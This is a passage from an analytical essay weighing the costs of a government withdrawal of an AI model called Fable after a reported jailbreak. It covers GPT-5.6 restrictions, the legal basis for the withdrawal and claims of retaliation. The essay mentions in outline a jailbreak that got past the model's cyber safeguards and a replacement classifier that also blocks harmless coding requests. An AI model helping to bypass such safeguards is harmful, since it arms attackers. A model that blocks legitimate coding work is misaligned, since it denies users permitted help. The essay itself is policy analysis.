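The second probability is 40 times the first, although both assume the same number of attackers. The difference comes entirely from what the bypass could unlock and what other models could do, and the government has not disclosed either fact.

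### What each mistake would have cost

Most users who lost Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 or a rival. If Fable was worth $5 million to $50 million a day more than these substitutes, losing it for 19 days cost about $100 million to $950 million. Some businesses also had to rebuild products at short notice, and some security work stopped. Other developers may have delayed useful models because they no longer knew what the government would allow. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Allowing up to another $1 billion for these effects brings the total to roughly $100 million to $2 billion.

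For the opposite mistake, we assume that a serious attack would have done $1 billion to $50 billion in preventable damage. The low figure could represent a series of ransomware attacks, and the high figure a long disruption of payment networks or hospitals. The withdrawal cost about the same whether or not Fable was dangerous, so the break-even probability is the cost of the withdrawal divided by the damage it would prevent.

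| Cost of the withdrawal | $1 billion of harm prevented | $10 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| $2 billion | Never worthwhile | 20% | 4% |

At a probability of 0.15 per cent, the withdrawal fails in all nine cases, and even the cheapest version would have to prevent about $67 billion of damage to pass. At 6 per cent, it passes in five. On these assumptions, the withdrawal was a mistake if officials had only Amazon's report, but may have been justified if they had evidence of a broad bypass. Someone who thought a much larger catastrophe was possible could justify it even at 0.15 per cent.

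Even where withdrawal was better than doing nothing, a narrower restriction might have been better than withdrawal. When Fable's safeguards block a request, the request now goes to Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to temporarily redirect almost all cybersecurity work this way, while leaving Fable available for everything else. Suppose that this would have cost $50 million, compared with $500 million for the withdrawal, and prevented 70 per cent of a $10 billion loss. If the probability of that loss was 6 per cent, the narrower restriction has an expected net benefit of $370 million, compared with $100 million for the withdrawal. The withdrawal is the better choice only if the probability is above 15 per cent.

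Whether the withdrawal was justified therefore depends partly on what Anthropic offered, which is disputed. Withdrawal is much harder to justify if Amodei was willing to accept a partial measure than if he refused them all and left officials to choose between withdrawal and nothing. It is also unclear whether a partial measure would have worked, since CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. A crude block on all security work might have been ready sooner than a precise one, but no one has shown that it would have been effective.

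The restriction on GPT-5.6 is easier to justify under the same method. No one yet depended on the model, about 20 companies could use it, and the broad launch was approved within two weeks. OpenAI said that the strongest version was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. That version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a full working attack on its own. Because the delay did little harm and there was some evidence of dangerous ability, even a fairly small chance of preventing harm could justify the delay.

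### The presumption and standard of proof in effect

Under the executive order, developers were free to release a model unless they chose to join a review. The 12 June letter reversed that presumption for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic now had to satisfy officials that the models were safe enough, and no one told the public what standard they had to meet. When Lutnick allowed the partial return, he wrote that he had determined "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). An official had earlier said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. That is a presumption based on capability, but the test that would define the level is classified.

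Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. In error-cost terms, a test that every model fails can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Anthropic could not have met the other condition officials mentioned, stronger government defences, with any evidence about its models, because only the government could do that work. That condition might still justify a delay, but then the government should have set itself a deadline.

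The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the restriction applied to all foreign nationals. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model. Officials therefore chose a law that gave them no suitable standard of proof for the risk they described. This doesn't show that the withdrawal was a false conviction, because an unlawful order can still prevent a disaster.

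In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department what its evidentiary thresholds were and whether it had tested all models in the same way. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the concern and had a chance to fix the problem first.

### How anyone could review the decision

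The restriction applied "until further notice", so it would not have lapsed by itself. Kessler said the type of letter Commerce sent did not require review by other departments. Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later. In practice, Anthropic's only effective recourse was private negotiation.

Spencer Fane's lawyers report that Anthropic promised in the settlement to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if it decides that Anthropic has broken these promises. The detailed terms are not public, and the letter provides no criteria, hearing or appeal.

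The secret framework may contain better procedures, but outsiders can't check. In August, officials said that it did not yet cover open-weight models, though they were considering including them (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). This gap looks like a weakness on error-cost grounds, because review before release matters most for open-weight models, whose weights no later order can recall.

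### Caution, false conviction or retaliation?

The best argument that the withdrawal was *justified caution* is that Amazon raised the alarm even though it stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. A competitor's complaint would be weak evidence. The government's technical staff also rejected the first fixes, which suggests that they had found a real weakness. Officials soon restricted GPT-5.6 as well. OpenAI reported that its strongest version performed about as well as Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, so the two decisions could reflect a consistent policy on capability.

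The argument that the withdrawal was a *false conviction* is that the reported jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but other researchers can repeat its comparison with weaker models, and outside experts supported it. The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, though, so government testers may have used the same weakness to reach more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately summarizes their view of the old safeguards, it counts heavily against the withdrawal.

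The third reading is *retaliation*. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal court in California later found one version of that designation unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). During the June dispute, an official complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might resolve the matter even if the models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. Amazon's chief executive had said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models (Fortune, 2026), yet only Anthropic received an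 export-control letter.

This evidence shows hostility but does not establish that it caused the decision. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*), and Anthropic did not openly accuse the administration of retaliation (Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026)). Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, which gave officials an innocent explanation for treating the companies differently. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

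Retaliation is also compatible with either of the other readings. Proving a bad motive would not prove a false conviction, because a hostile official might withdraw a model that really is dangerous. Nor would disproving it show that the withdrawal did more good than harm, since an honest official might withdraw a harmless model.

### Why the models' return does not settle the question

Under all three readings, the government would eventually lift the restriction. Cautious officials would lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem, and mistaken officials would lift it once they realised that the problem was minor. Officials who wanted to punish the company could stop once it had made concessions. Anthropic's cooperation doesn't show which reading is right either. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open conflict with the government could have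 interfered with the sale, so it had reason to accept conditions it thought unnecessary.

The restored model was also different from the one withdrawn. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. A safe record since July therefore can't show that the earlier version was safe. The new filter also has a drawback, as it blocks more harmless coding requests.

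Better evidence may exist, because Anthropic required customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days. If investigators preserved the records from 9 to 12 June, they could check whether attackers had found the same jailbreak and, if so, how they used it. Investigators could also run the government's original tests on the old version of Fable, the new version and GPT-5.5. If the old Fable was no more useful to an attacker than GPT-5.5, that would be good evidence of a false conviction. If it was much more useful, and the new filter removed the difference, the case for caution would be stronger.

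### When officials have other motives

The error-cost framework assumes that the person applying it wants to keep the public cost of mistakes low. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs the public $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Withdrawal is then justified if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 per cent. If an official dislikes the developer and values hurting it as much as saving the public $400 million, the official's threshold falls to 1 per cent. If the official wants to protect the developer to the same extent, it rises to 9 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous would therefore be withdrawn if the official disliked its developer, and would stay on sale otherwise.

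Hostile motives also make a restriction less informative to outsiders. An outsider might initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5 per cent. If honest officials restrict 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones, learning of a restriction should raise that estimate to 46 per cent. If hostile officials restrict 95 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of harmless ones, the estimate should rise only to 8 per cent. An outsider who can't see the evidence and doesn't know the motive has little reason to trust either figure.

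Government power over model releases can cause harm even when officials judge the models correctly. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration with the power to approve releases could demand concessions, including restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines only one political party getting early access to a powerful model before an election. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* adds that large developers may welcome such discretion if they expect to benefit. Even a restriction on a dangerous model could frighten other companies out of criticising the government. An analyst could count these effects among a rule's harms, but there is no agreed way to value them, and a tally of right and wrong decisions would omit them.

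A legislator can limit the problem without knowing what any official is thinking, for example by requiring a judge to rule within two days on whether a withdrawal may take effect. If a model has a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous, and withdrawing a dangerous model would prevent $10 billion of harm spread evenly over 19 days, a two-day wait has an expected cost of about $63 million. Leaving aside the judge's own mistakes, the wait is worthwhile if the judge would stop a needless $500 million withdrawal more than about 13 per cent of the time. For an attack that could happen overnight, the order could take effect at once and the judge could review it afterwards. In either case, the judge would need to see, in confidence, how comparable models from other developers had performed on the same tests.
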